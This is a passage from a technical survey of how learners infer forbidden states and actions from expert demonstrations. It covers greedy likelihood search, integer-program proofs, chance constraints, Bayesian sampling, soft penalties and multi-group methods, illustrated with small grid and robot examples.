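
The list also contained three cells that had no obstacle. No single threshold removes both this kind of error and the missing obstacle cells. A lower threshold would have added the missing cells, but Scobee and Sastry note that it could also have added more cells without obstacles.

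In his thesis, Scobee examined the three extra cells by comparing the walks that the model predicts under the true obstacle with those it predicts under the learned list. The learned list matched the volunteers' walks better, because the extra cells shifted the predicted walks to the left of the obstacle, where people had gone. He concludes that the algorithm was working as intended and that something outside the model may have influenced the walkers. If so, that influence was a preference, which a learner will record as a prohibition if it can explain behaviour only by prohibitions.

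Chance could also have contributed. If each volunteer walked once, the probability that all 16 would miss a legal cell that only just passed the threshold is about 20%, and a floor has many cells. More walks would correct a chance error, but if the volunteers shared a preference for the left, more walks would only strengthen the false inference that the right is forbidden.

### Who still uses the greedy search

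McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, kept the same search but changed the underlying model to allow for actions with random outcomes. Their learner still adds one state or action at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the sum over allowed behaviour. They tested it with 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction. The first three picks made the demonstrations far more likely, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth pick was still a true constraint, but the sixth was false. It lay right at the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered, while true constraints outside that area remained undetected. The scores predict this pattern because the model assigns a small probability to visits at the edge of the demonstrated area and almost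 none to visits farther out.

Stocking and colleagues apply the same ranking to a pendulum, after dividing its continuous motion into cells. They compare 100 candidate regions of equal size to find the most likely one.

Most later researchers have kept the likelihood but stopped using the greedy search. Anwar and colleagues start from the same formula, but train a network to score state-action pairs instead of adding constraints to a list. Of the 18 methods that Liu and colleagues tabulate in their 2024 survey, only four work with discrete states and actions, the setting the greedy search was designed for. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, still mention greedy solutions as a way to search through combinations of constraints, a problem they call intractable. Their own method trains a network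 to estimate the probability that a state is among those the experts visited, and uses the estimate to judge whether the state is safe, without trying to recover the constraints.

The useless optimum is still a problem when networks are used. Papadopoulos and Vouros criticise methods, such as that of Anwar and colleagues, that multiply the scores of all the steps in a trajectory. One step unlike anything in the demonstrations can make such a method treat the whole trajectory as unsafe, and the agent may become very conservative. They also describe the opposite failure, in which the network gives a step a score near 0.5, classifying it as neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. A high enough reward can then lead the agent to take that step even though it may be unsafe.

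## Which states can be proved forbidden?

A likelihood ranks constraints, but even the top-ranked one may be wrong. Chou and colleagues showed in 2018 how a learner can prove that particular states are forbidden. The proof requires the expert to always take the best route that the constraint allows, which is a stricter assumption than the maximum entropy model makes.

The learner also has to know the cost of every trajectory (the reward with its sign reversed), the start and the goal, how the system moves, and the limits on its controls. It then looks for trajectories that meet these requirements and have a lower cost than the demonstration. An optimal expert would not have chosen the demonstration if any of these trajectories were allowed, so each of them must break the unknown constraint at some point.

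On the nine-cell map, only the short route is better than the expert's detour, and B1 is the only cell on that route that the expert did not visit. B1 must therefore be forbidden if the constraint forbids only whole cells. If the constraint can also forbid single moves, the detour does not prove that B1 is forbidden.

### Sampling the cheaper trajectories

On a small map, the learner can list every lower-cost trajectory. A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues sample them.

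Suppose a robot has to get from the point (0, 0) to the point (2, 0) in exactly two steps, each at most two metres long. The cost is the sum of the squared step lengths, and only the points where the robot stands count as states. The expert stops on the way at (1, 1), for a cost of 2 + 2 = 4. A stop at $(x, y)$ would have cost

$$2(x-1)^2 + 2y^2 + 2,$$

which is less than 4 everywhere inside the circle of radius 1 around (1, 0). Every point in that circle would have been a cheaper place to stop, so every one of them is forbidden.

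To sample such a set, Chou and colleagues use a standard procedure called *hit-and-run*:

1. Start from the demonstration.
2. Choose a random direction in which to change the trajectory.
3. Find how far the trajectory can change along that line, both ways, while it stays cheaper than the demonstration and obeys the known rules.
4. Jump to a random point on that stretch of the line, record the new trajectory, and repeat from there.

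In the example, the first random direction might be straight down from (1, 1). Every point between there and (1, −1) has a lower cost, and the jump might end at (1, 0.2). If the next direction is sideways, the next jump can end anywhere between $x = 0.02$ and $x = 1.98$. After many jumps, the samples are spread evenly over the circle. A trajectory with twenty free stops works the same way, except that each jump changes forty coordinates.

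The difficulty of the third step depends on the shape of the set of lower-cost trajectories. For a system with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, this set is an ellipsoid, and the learner can find the ends of the line by solving a quadratic equation. Other convex costs require a numerical search for the ends. If the set is not convex, the line may cross it in several separate pieces. The learner then tries a random jump and narrows the range whenever it lands outside the set. The samples still eventually spread out evenly, but more slowly.

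Systems with little freedom of movement are the slowest to sample. For a simple robot that can step in any direction, Chou and colleagues sampled 300,000 trajectories in 11.5 minutes. For a car that can only steer, 10,000 trajectories took two hours, about 300 times as long per trajectory.

### The integer program

The learner next divides the space into $G$ cells and gives each cell $z$ a variable $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. The demonstrations and the cheaper trajectories become two kinds of condition:

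$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1.$$

The first condition requires every cell on a demonstration to be safe, and the second requires at least one cell to be forbidden on each trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration. Together they form an *integer program*, a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each solution is a candidate, meaning a forbidden set that fits all the data.

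The nine-cell map has $2^9 = 512$ possible sets of forbidden cells. The demonstration clears five cells, which leaves 16 candidates. The lower-cost trajectory rules out the eight that do not contain B1. Nothing in the data concerns A3, B3 or C3, so the remaining eight candidates cover every combination of those three.

A single solution to the program does not prove that any particular cell is forbidden, because forbidding every unvisited cell is always a solution. A cell is certainly forbidden only if it is forbidden in every solution. Listing all the solutions could take an exhaustive search, so Chou and colleagues test one cell at a time. They declare the cell safe and check whether the program still has a solution. If it has none, the cell must be forbidden. Declaring B1 safe leaves the two-move route with no forbidden cell, which contradicts the second condition, so B1 must be forbidden.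 Declaring B3 safe causes no contradiction, so B3 could be either safe or forbidden. The whole map needs at most one test per cell.

When the learner declares a cell safe, forbidding every other unvisited cell gives it the best chance of still finding a solution. This fails, proving the declared cell forbidden, only if some trajectory with a better objective value than a demonstration runs through that cell and otherwise stays on cells that demonstrations have shown to be safe. The program can never prove an unvisited cell safe, because forbidding all unvisited cells is always consistent with the demonstrations. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, get around this by assuming that the forbidden set has a simple shape, such as a box.

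Liu and colleagues describe a common procedure that skips this test. The learner plans its best path, marks as forbidden the part the expert never visited, and plans again until its path matches the expert's. The resulting list accounts for the demonstration, but if the marked part covers five cells and only one is a pit, the other four are false positives.

### Why small changes settle more

A long, lower-cost trajectory gives little information about which cells are forbidden. If it crosses five cells that no demonstration has cleared, it rules out only the one in 32 candidates that leave all five open. If it crosses only one uncleared cell, it rules out half of the candidates and proves that the cell is forbidden.

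Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of a demonstration fixed and vary only a short stretch. If moving a single point lowers the trajectory's cost, the new point must be forbidden, because the expert has already shown the rest to be safe. The learner can sample these stretches separately when lowering the cost of a stretch always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory. This holds when the total cost is a sum over the steps, as it usually is in robot planning.

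### A U-shaped obstacle on 25 cells

Chou and colleagues illustrate the method on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle. The agent can move in eight directions and aims to minimize path length. At the start, any of the grid's $2^{25}$ subsets, about 33.6 million, could be the forbidden set. The grid is small enough to list every trajectory shorter than a demonstrated one, so the method doesn't need sampling.

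| Demonstrations | Unvisited cells | Candidates from demonstrations alone | Candidates with cheaper trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 3 |

The demonstrations alone never prove that a cell is forbidden. They only reduce the number of unvisited cells, and any of the $2^8 = 256$ subsets of the eight that remain could be the forbidden set. The trajectories with lower objective values than the demonstrations narrow these 256 possibilities to three.

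All three candidates forbid the same six of the eight cells, so those six are proved forbidden. One candidate also forbids both remaining cells, while the other two each forbid a different one. At least one of these two cells must therefore be forbidden, but neither can be proved forbidden from the data, even though both are part of the obstacle.

More demonstrations would not resolve this. To prove one of the two cells forbidden, the learner needs a trajectory that passes through that cell, avoids the other, and does better on the task objective than a demonstration. Chou and colleagues found that no choice of start and goal produces one. If one of the cells were safe, an expert could settle the question by starting a demonstration there, but both are forbidden, so no expert will start in either.

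The counts also show that the first two demonstrations were enough to prove all six cells forbidden. The third and fourth each showed that two more cells are safe and divided the number of candidates by exactly four. Learning that two undetermined cells are safe accounts for that whole reduction, so these demonstrations added nothing about the other cells.

### How deep a proof can reach

Some forbidden states are out of reach of any proof of this kind. Let $\Delta x$ be the greatest distance that the system can move in one time step, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the true forbidden set. The learnability theorem of Chou and colleagues states that every state that the learner can prove forbidden lies in

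$$\{x \in \mathcal{A} : \text{the distance from } x \text{ to the boundary of } \mathcal{A} \text{ is at most } \Delta x\}.$$

The learner can prove states forbidden only in an outer shell of the forbidden set, one time step thick. A proof requires a lower-cost trajectory on which every state except the one in question is safe. The states immediately before and after it are then safe, so it lies within one time step of a safe state.

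For example, if a square obstacle has sides of three metres and a robot moves at most half a metre per step, a proof can cover at most the outer half metre of the obstacle. The inner square, which is two metres on each side and makes up 44% of the obstacle's area, can never be proved forbidden.

A complete shell would still keep this robot out. Chou, Berenson and Ozay prove in the journal version of their work, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (2021), that any trajectory that enters the forbidden set from safe ground has at least one state in the shell. But the theorem only sets an upper limit on what a learner can prove forbidden, and the learner often proves much less than the whole shell.

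Which states can be proved forbidden depends partly on the cost function. When the cost is path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration can't be used to prove any state forbidden, because no alternative is shorter. Similarly, the states just inside a long straight wall stay unproved, because a path that enters the wall for a single step is no shorter than one that runs alongside it. States at corners are easier to prove forbidden, because an expert who has to go around a corner could have shortened the path by cutting across it.

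The dynamics must also allow at least two ways to get from the start to the goal in the given number of steps. Otherwise, there is no alternative to compare with the demonstration. A train on a single track at a fixed speed has only one way to reach its goal, so its journeys cannot be used to prove that states beside the track are forbidden.

In continuous time, the time step shrinks to zero and a trajectory cannot skip any points along its path, so the shell shrinks to the boundary of the forbidden set. The learner can then prove nothing about the interior. Chou and colleagues avoid this by sampling the trajectory at discrete times and assigning each sample to a cell. This lets the learner prove whole cells forbidden, including parts of the interior, but some of those cells may be safe.

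### When the proof holds

In the journal version, a proved cell is guaranteed to be forbidden only if no grid cell contains both safe and forbidden states. For continuous motion, the learner must also record at least one point in every cell that a trajectory crosses. If either requirement fails, Chou and colleagues guarantee only that the proved cells lie within a certain distance of the obstacle. For systems that move in discrete steps, the 2018 paper instead required the obstacle to be at least one step thick.

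| Every cell wholly safe or wholly forbidden | A recorded point in every crossed cell | Where the proved cells lie |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | inside the true forbidden set |
| no | yes | within $R^*$ of it |
| no | no | within $D^* + R^*$ of it |

Here $R^*$ is the radius of the smallest ball that can hold any cell, and $D^*$ is the greatest distance between two points on any sampled stretch of trajectory.

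The first kind of error occurs where an obstacle fills only part of a cell. A lower-cost trajectory through the forbidden part can prove the whole cell forbidden, including its safe part. Smaller cells reduce this error.

The second kind occurs when the recorded moments are too far apart. Suppose a lower-cost trajectory crosses a thin wall between two recorded points, so that none of its recorded points lies in the wall. The program still requires at least one of the cells containing those points to be forbidden. If all but one have been shown to be safe, the learner "proves" that the last one is forbidden, although it may be open ground some way from the wall.

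A partly filled cell can also lead the learner to mark a harmless cell as proved forbidden, and the published proof of the $R^*$ bound does not cover this case. Suppose a wall fills half of a cell and a demonstration passes through the other half. The learner marks the whole cell as safe. A lower-cost trajectory then hits the wall in that cell and continues through a harmless, unvisited cell. The harmless cell is the only one on the trajectory not marked safe, so the learner concludes that it is forbidden. This cell can be a full step away from the wall, which may be much farther than $R^*$.

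Chou and colleagues recognise that a badly fitting grid can make the program treat safe states as forbidden and leave it without a solution. When a demonstration shows that the last suspected cell on a lower-cost trajectory is safe, they discard that trajectory. This corrects a false proof once someone visits the cell, but an agent that obeys the list will stay away because the cell is listed as forbidden.

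### An expert who is not quite optimal

The argument fails if the expert could have done better, because a lower-cost trajectory may then be legal. Chou and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstration costs at most $1 + \delta$ times as much as the best legal trajectory. If the demonstration costs $c$, the best legal trajectory costs at least $c/(1+\delta)$, and any trajectory that costs less than that must still be forbidden.

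If the margin allowed for the expert's suboptimality is too large, the learner can't prove that any state is forbidden. On the nine-cell map, the expert's detour costs 4 and the route through B1 costs 2. If the expert's route may cost up to 50% more than the optimum, any route that costs less than 2.67 is certainly forbidden, so the learner can still prove that B1 is forbidden. If the expert's route may cost up to twice the optimum, the limit falls to 2. The route through B1 is not below that limit, so the learner can prove nothing.

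To keep using the trajectories above the limit, Chou and colleagues give each one a probability $p$ of being unsafe. They let the variables $O(z)$ take any value between 0 and 1, and require the values along each of these trajectories to add up to at least its $p$. The resulting values suggest which cells may be unsafe, without guaranteeing the status of any cell.

The argument can also fail when a demonstration is only *locally* optimal, as the journal version acknowledges. This means that no small change improves the demonstration, although a quite different route would be better. For example, a walker may have perfected one route around a lake when the far side is shorter and open. The argument would then imply that every route along the far side is unsafe. The method covers this case only if the learner has a bound on how much worse the chosen route can be than the best one overall.

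### Cars and human drivers

In most of the experiments, Chou and colleagues compare the true obstacle with both the cells proved forbidden and a best guess. For the guess, they choose the candidate in which neighbouring cells agree most often, since real obstacles are usually solid. The guess can include cells that have not been proved forbidden.

For a robot that could step in any direction, the guess matched a U-shaped obstacle exactly from eleven demonstrations around it. The proved set was much smaller, partly because of the obstacle's long straight edges, so most of the guess's accuracy came from the assumption that obstacles are solid. That assumption would not help identify a single dangerous cell in open ground.

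The next test used a standard model of a car that drives forward at constant speed and can only steer, with demonstrations that minimised travel time. The guess came close to the true obstacle, but this time some cells in the proved set were safe. Some sampled trajectories had saved time by cutting through the obstacle, then used part of that time passing through a corner that no demonstration covered. They were still faster than the demonstrations overall, so the method inferred that they were unsafe and attributed this partly to the corner.

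These false proofs don't contradict the theorem, because the recorded points were too far apart to meet its second requirement. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that the proved cells lie within $D^* + R^* = 8.2$ units of the obstacle. The map was about eight units wide, so almost every cell was within that distance anyway. Chou and colleagues observed that the real errors were much smaller than the bound and that further demonstrations removed them.

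Chou and colleagues also recorded people in a driving simulator, who had to steer around a box and between trees. They treated any trajectory with a cost below 90% of the driver's as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that a trajectory was unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0. This amounts to assuming that the drivers' costs were at most about 11% above the optimum. The resulting map had the largest error of all the experiments, which they had expected because some labels would be wrong.

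Their last example needed only one demonstration. A robot crosses hilly ground and slips wherever the slope is 0.05 or more. The learner divides the possible slopes into about thirty narrow intervals and treats each as a cell, so the number of cells doesn't grow with the terrain. All places with slopes in the same interval share a cell, and a single crossing passes over many slopes. The learner recovered the limit exactly, but it was given slope as the property that mattered.

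### Proof and likelihood on the same evidence

In the earlier example of the walk to the station, everyone takes the road. The alley would give a higher reward than the road, so a single optimal walker who takes the road proves that the alley's cell is forbidden. The hill would give a lower reward, so an optimal walker would avoid it whether or not it was forbidden, and the proof leaves its status undecided. The greedy likelihood search listed both cells as forbidden, which may be a false positive for the hill.

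If the walkers are only as consistent as the maximum entropy model assumes, about a third of them would take the road or the hill even with nothing forbidden. A learner that assumed they were optimal would wrongly treat any one of these walks as proof that the alley is forbidden, and would not notice the mistake until somebody walked through the alley. More demonstrations protect both methods against this error, because many independent walkers would almost never all avoid an open alley.

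The proof is as vulnerable as the likelihood search to a single demonstrator who breaks the rules and to a habit that all demonstrators share. If they all kept farther from an obstacle than necessary, the proof would wrongly classify parts of the safe space around it as forbidden, because a closer route would have been more efficient.

When its assumptions hold, the proof never marks an allowed cell as forbidden, so Chou and colleagues call the resulting set *conservative*. The word can mislead readers about safety, because an agent that avoids only the proved cells may still enter the unproved part of an obstacle or a pit that no lower-cost trajectory crossed. The agent could be certain of safety only by staying on cells that demonstrators have visited.

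The evidence leaves open the status of cells that are neither visited nor proved forbidden. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson keep a belief over all the constraints that fit the demonstrations, and plan routes that weigh performance against the chance of violating a constraint. The belief depends on the weight given to each candidate. With equal weights, each of the two doubtful cells on the 5-by-5 grid would be forbidden with probability two thirds, although both are part of the obstacle.

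## What if the world is random, the demonstrators err, or their goals are unknown?

The greedy search and the integer program require that every action has a certain outcome, that demonstrators never break the constraint, and that they all pursue one goal known to the learner. Real demonstrations seldom meet these conditions, because people slip on ice and cut through the forbidden alley when they are late. Researchers have relaxed the conditions one or two at a time. Simply labeling an entry on the list "forbidden" then no longer fully describes what the learner has found out about it.

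### When luck decides part of the route

Scobee and Sastry weight each trajectory by its reward, which makes sense if the demonstrator controls the whole trajectory. In a random world, chance determines part of it. The simplest extension, which Ziebart and colleagues offered as an approximation, multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability that its actions would lead to its states.

Suppose a walker can take a road, with a reward of −2, or a footbridge, with a reward of 0 when it is dry and −4 when it is icy. Each condition occurs half the time, and the walker finds out which only on the bridge. Both choices are worth −2 on average, but the extended model gives the bridge a weight of $0.5e^{0} + 0.5e^{-4} = 0.509$ and the road a weight of $e^{-2} = 0.135$, so it predicts that 79% of walkers will take the bridge. It also predicts that 98% of those walkers will find the bridge dry,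 although it is dry only half the time. A learner with this model would expect too much traffic on the bridge and would be too quick to infer that the bridge is forbidden when people took the road.

McPherson and colleagues replace it with *maximum causal entropy*, a model that is as random as possible at each decision given only what the walker knows by then. It works backwards from the end of the run and calculates a value for each action and each state:

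$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s')\right], \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q_t(s,a)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for one step, $s'$ is the next state, and the sum covers the allowed actions. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is $e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$. The average over random outcomes now comes before the exponential, so the road and the bridge both have a value of −2, and half of the walkers take each. If every action has only one possible outcome, the route probabilities are the same as before.

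The learner still ranks constraints by how much allowed behaviour they remove, but averaging over random outcomes changes the score. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, and a constraint leaves a quarter of the later options after one and all of them after the other. The simple average of these fractions is 0.625, but McPherson and colleagues average the logarithms, which corresponds to 0.5.

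### Forbidding a risk instead of a state

Randomness also makes it unclear what a ban on a state requires. On the grid that McPherson and colleagues used, the agent chooses one of eight directions, but with probability 0.1 it moves in one of the other seven instead. Suppose one cell is forbidden. A rule that removes only the moves certain to enter that cell would remove nothing, because even a step straight at it misses one time in ten. A rule that removes every move that might enter it would leave all the neighbouring cells with no allowed moves, making them empty states. The ban would then spread until the only allowed move left was to stand still at the goal.

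A *chance constraint* lies between these extremes. It gives each forbidden state $x$ a threshold $\psi(x)$ and allows an action only if

$$P(s_{t+1} = x \mid s_t, a_t) \le \psi(x).$$

A threshold of 0 makes the state constraint hard, and a threshold of 1 removes it. Bans on actions need no threshold, because the agent always controls its own actions.

McPherson and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25. A step aimed at a forbidden cell enters it with probability 0.9, so the constraint rules out that step. A step past the cell enters it with probability 0.1/7, or about 0.014, so the agent may walk alongside it. On this grid, any threshold between those two probabilities would have allowed and forbidden the same moves.

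The threshold limits the risk of each step, but these risks add up over a run. An agent that takes twenty steps past forbidden cells, each with a 0.014 chance of slipping into one, has a 25% chance of entering at least one. An entry such as "B1, at most 0.25" on the list therefore doesn't show how likely the agent is to enter B1 during a whole run.

The learner can also set the threshold from the demonstrations by choosing the lowest value that allows every demonstrated action, because a lower threshold always makes the demonstrations more likely. This favors larger forbidden sets, which is also a problem with the greedy search. McPherson and colleagues therefore put a lower limit on the threshold, so that every state next to $x$ keeps at least one allowed action.

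With this definition, a demonstrator who slips into a forbidden cell no longer makes the learner treat that cell as allowed, because the learner uses the risk of the chosen action instead of its result. A deliberate violation still has that effect. If one demonstrator in a hundred walks straight at a cell, the cell's threshold rises to 0.9, and on this grid the constraint then forbids nothing.

In the test with 100 simulated demonstrations, McPherson and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.25 for every true and candidate state constraint, so they did not test whether the learner can recover the demonstrators' attitude to risk. The gains had already dropped off before the fifth pick, which was correct, and the sixth, which was misplaced, so the size of the gain was a poor guide to whether a late pick was a true constraint.

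### A probability for every cell

The greedy search returns a single list of constraints without showing how certain each one is. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead infers a probability distribution over possible constraints. The learner starts with a *prior*, the probability that each cell is forbidden before any demonstrations are seen, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

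There are too many possible lists to score them all, so the usual technique is to sample them by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. For a map of cells with even priors, it works like this:

1. Start with a random list of forbidden cells.
2. Pick a cell at random. Add it if it is not on the list, and remove it if it is.
3. Calculate how probable the demonstrations are under the changed list.
4. Keep the change if the probability has risen. If it has fallen, keep the change with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one.
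5. Repeat from step 2 many times.

The share of sampled lists that contain a cell is an estimate of the probability that the cell is forbidden.

In the walk to the station, three people take the road and none use the alley or the hill. Suppose the current list of forbidden places contains only the hill. Adding the alley raises the probability of the three walks from 0.02 to 1, so the sampler keeps the change. If it then tries removing the hill, the probability falls to 0.39, so it keeps that change 39% of the time. In the long run, the hill is on 72% of the lists and the alley is on 98%.

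These percentages depend on the prior as well as on the walks.

| Prior for each cell | Walkers who take the road | Alley forbidden | Hill forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 98% | 72% |
| 10% | 3 | 77% | 20% |
| 50% | 10 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 10% | 10 | over 99.9% | 72% |

With a prior of 10%, three walkers are not enough to make the hill a likely constraint, but ten raise its probability to 72%. The evidence about the alley soon outweighs any reasonable prior, but the conclusion about a cell like the hill depends on the prior, so someone has to decide how common to assume forbidden cells are.

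The probabilities also show where evidence is missing. On the nine-cell map, if routes can have at most four moves, adding B3 to the forbidden set or removing it doesn't change the probability of the detour. The sampler accepts every such change, so the probability that B3 is forbidden stays at its prior. A designer can look for cells like this and ask for a demonstration that would settle whether they are forbidden. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest this use, called active learning, and also propose using the distribution to plan policies that are robust to what the learner does not know.

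Papadimitriou and colleagues' method can also learn from partial trajectories and from unconnected state-action pairs, such as the few steps a walker takes across a camera's view. It can handle random outcomes and suboptimal demonstrators. They report that it learns constraints more accurately than earlier methods and produces safer policies as a result. For larger problems, they propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints in separate parts of the map and then combines them.

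To act on the probabilities, an agent needs to turn them back into a constraint. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the obvious choice, the average, may be less strict than the true constraint. In their method, the user chooses a confidence level, say 90%, and the learner looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

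The method estimates a distribution over the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with each expert's and adds to two counts, one for "feasible" and one for "infeasible". If the counts are three and zero, the average estimate is that 80% of people would call the trajectory safe, but the learner can be 90% confident only that the share is at least 56%. With counts of twenty and zero, that lower limit rises to 90%. The constraint is therefore strict when there are few demonstrations and loosens as more are added.

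The user also states how much reward the agent must be able to earn. If the best policy under the learned constraint earns less, the method reports that it needs more demonstrations. The method still assumes that the experts were optimal under the true constraint.

Being more confident that a list includes every forbidden cell means accepting more false positives. In the second row of the table, a list that contains only the alley has an 80% chance of including every forbidden cell. A user who wants 90% has to add the hill, even though it is probably open.

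### Good, bad and very bad examples

People who can't write down a constraint may still recognise a demonstration that violates it. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) lets a person sort demonstrations into groups, from best to worst. The learner then looks for constraints that explain the ranking. Unlike the methods described so far, this one needs demonstrations that violate the constraint.

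A designer first supplies features, such as "the robot is in the red region". Each feature has a switch that marks whether it is a constraint, and a penalty that applies when the switch is on. At each step the sampler either flips a switch or changes a penalty, and it accepts or rejects the change as described above. Finally, it returns the most probable switch settings and penalties.

The likelihood comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard formula for the probability that someone prefers one option to another. Papadimitriou and Brown apply it to the average reward per step, $\bar r$, and add a margin $m$:

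$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar r_i - m}}{e^{\beta \bar r_i - m} + e^{\beta \bar r_j}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and no margin, a demonstration that averages −1 is preferred to one that averages −2 with probability 0.73. A margin of 1 lowers that probability to 0.5, so the learner has to make the penalty larger before the ranking becomes probable again. Margins therefore let a person indicate that hitting a pedestrian is much worse than brushing a branch, which a plain ranking cannot express.

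In one test, a simulated point moved across a plane with two forbidden regions. Entering the orange region carried a penalty of 10, and entering the red one carried a penalty of 100. Three groups of sixty demonstrations gave 10,800 pairs to compare, without anyone judging the pairs one by one. The learner identified both regions as constraints. A version without the switches also penalized features that were not constraints.

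Without margins, however, the learner underestimated how bad the red region was. Its estimate improved greatly when Papadimitriou and Brown specified that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad groups. They took this ratio from the true rewards, so the experiment does not show that people can judge such ratios.

They then hid one position limit from each of two simulated running robots. The first was penalized beyond position 8 and the second beyond position 10. The mean squared error in the learned limit was 0.073 for the first robot and 0.20 for the second. The soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues had errors of 69.74 and 103.37, which correspond to missing by about eight and ten units. It tended to put the limit close to where the robots started.

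The ranking method had 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, correctly labelled, while its competitor had 200 that were all treated as good, though some broke the limit. Examples from both sides of a limit make it much easier to locate. Every demonstration in these tests came from a simulated agent, so the bad ones did no harm, but nobody would deliberately collect bad demonstrations with a real car and pedestrian.

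### Rules that people sometimes break

The greedy search will not forbid the alley if even one late commuter walks through it. Glazier and colleagues avoid this in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* by learning penalties instead of bans. On their 9-by-9 grid, the learner adjusts 92 penalties at once, one for each of the 81 cells, 8 actions and 3 cell colours.

The learner compares how often each feature occurs under the current model with how often it occurs in the demonstrations. It raises the penalty on features that occur more often under the model and lowers the penalty on those that occur less often, repeating this until the frequencies match.

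Suppose one walker in twenty takes the alley to the station. With no penalty, the model predicts that two thirds will. A penalty of 3.6 points lowers that to one in twenty. If only one walker in a thousand took the alley, the penalty would have to be 7.6. If nobody did, no finite penalty would be enough, because the model would still predict that some walkers would. The penalty would keep growing until training stopped, with a hard constraint as the limiting case.

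The learner can thus use data on which the greedy search would have failed, and it keeps information about severity that a list discards. But its output is harder to read, because it is 92 numbers instead of a few forbidden entries, and a reader has to decide which are large enough to matter. Also, if only one cell on the map is green, a penalty on that cell has the same effect as a penalty on green, so the demonstrations cannot determine how to divide the total between them.

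To recover a list, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty $w$ into a probability:

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w - \sigma)/\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how widely the rewards vary across the original and the learned model. A penalty equal to $\sigma$ gives a probability of 0.5, and anything above a chosen cut-off counts as forbidden. With a cut-off of 0.6, the penalty has to exceed about $1.4\sigma$.

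These probabilities differ in meaning from those in the Bayesian method because they reflect how large a penalty is compared with the other rewards, and the amount of evidence does not directly affect them. A penalty of zero still gives 0.27. If a million walkers avoid a puddle only when it is convenient, the puddle gets a low probability, even if the learner can be certain that people mildly dislike it. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole map, one very severe constraint can also lower the probabilities of all the others.

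Glazier and colleagues compared the resulting list with the greedy search, using ten sets of 100 demonstrations on Scobee and Sastry's grid. A cut-off of 0.6 gave the best results overall. At that cut-off, the learned model fitted the demonstrations about as well as the greedy one, with an equal or lower false positive rate. Cut-offs above 0.7 reduced false positives further but made the fit worse, because the list left out too many constraints. They chose the cut-off on the same grid they used for the comparison, so it might not work as well elsewhere.

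In further tests on random grids, where one move in ten failed, the learner almost never added a constraint that did not exist, even with few demonstrations. Every true penalty was 50 points, so the tests give little evidence about whether the method can distinguish serious violations from minor ones.

Glazier and colleagues did not count false negatives, the constraints that the learner missed. They argue that such a count would be misleading because the demonstrations contain no information about forbidden cells far from any reasonable path. That is a fair reason not to penalize the learner, but the omission still matters to anyone who plans to send an agent into those parts of the map.

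### Demonstrators with different goals

All the methods so far assume that the reward is known and only the constraint is unknown. If the assumed reward is wrong, the learner can mistake a preference for a constraint. For example, a hiker who likes grass will walk around every rock, and a learner that assumes hikers take the shortest path may infer that rocks are forbidden.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, learn the goals and the constraint together. Their method, MOCI, assumes that the demonstrators belong to a fixed number of groups. Members of a group share the same preferences, given as a weight for each feature, and all groups obey the same forbidden set. Nobody tells the learner who belongs to which group. It repeats three steps:

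1. Estimate how probable it is that each trajectory came from each group.
2. Update each group's size and preferences to fit its share of the trajectories.
3. Among the cells that no demonstrator visited, find the one whose prohibition would make the trajectories most probable, and add it to the list. Continue until the next cell would improve the fit by less than a threshold.

The first step can split a trajectory between groups. For example, if two groups are equally large and a trajectory has a probability of 0.03 under the first group's preferences and 0.01 under the second's, it counts 75% towards the first group and 25% towards the second. The third step is the greedy search with a pooled score.

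Demonstrators with different preferences can make the list of forbidden states more accurate, because they visit different places. If some hikers prefer rocks and others prefer grass, their routes show that both are allowed. Only the cells that both groups avoid remain candidates for the list.

Shah and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid of grass, rocks, ordinary ground and forbidden water. Ten trajectories came from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks, all with the same start and goal. The learner received the 20 trajectories in random order without labels. It correctly learned both preferences and added the water cells to its list of forbidden states.

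It also listed several cells that were not water, including an ordinary one at the top right. Neither kind of agent had ever gone there. Shah and colleagues attribute these false positives to the limited coverage of the demonstrations. More groups would help only if some had a reason to visit those cells.

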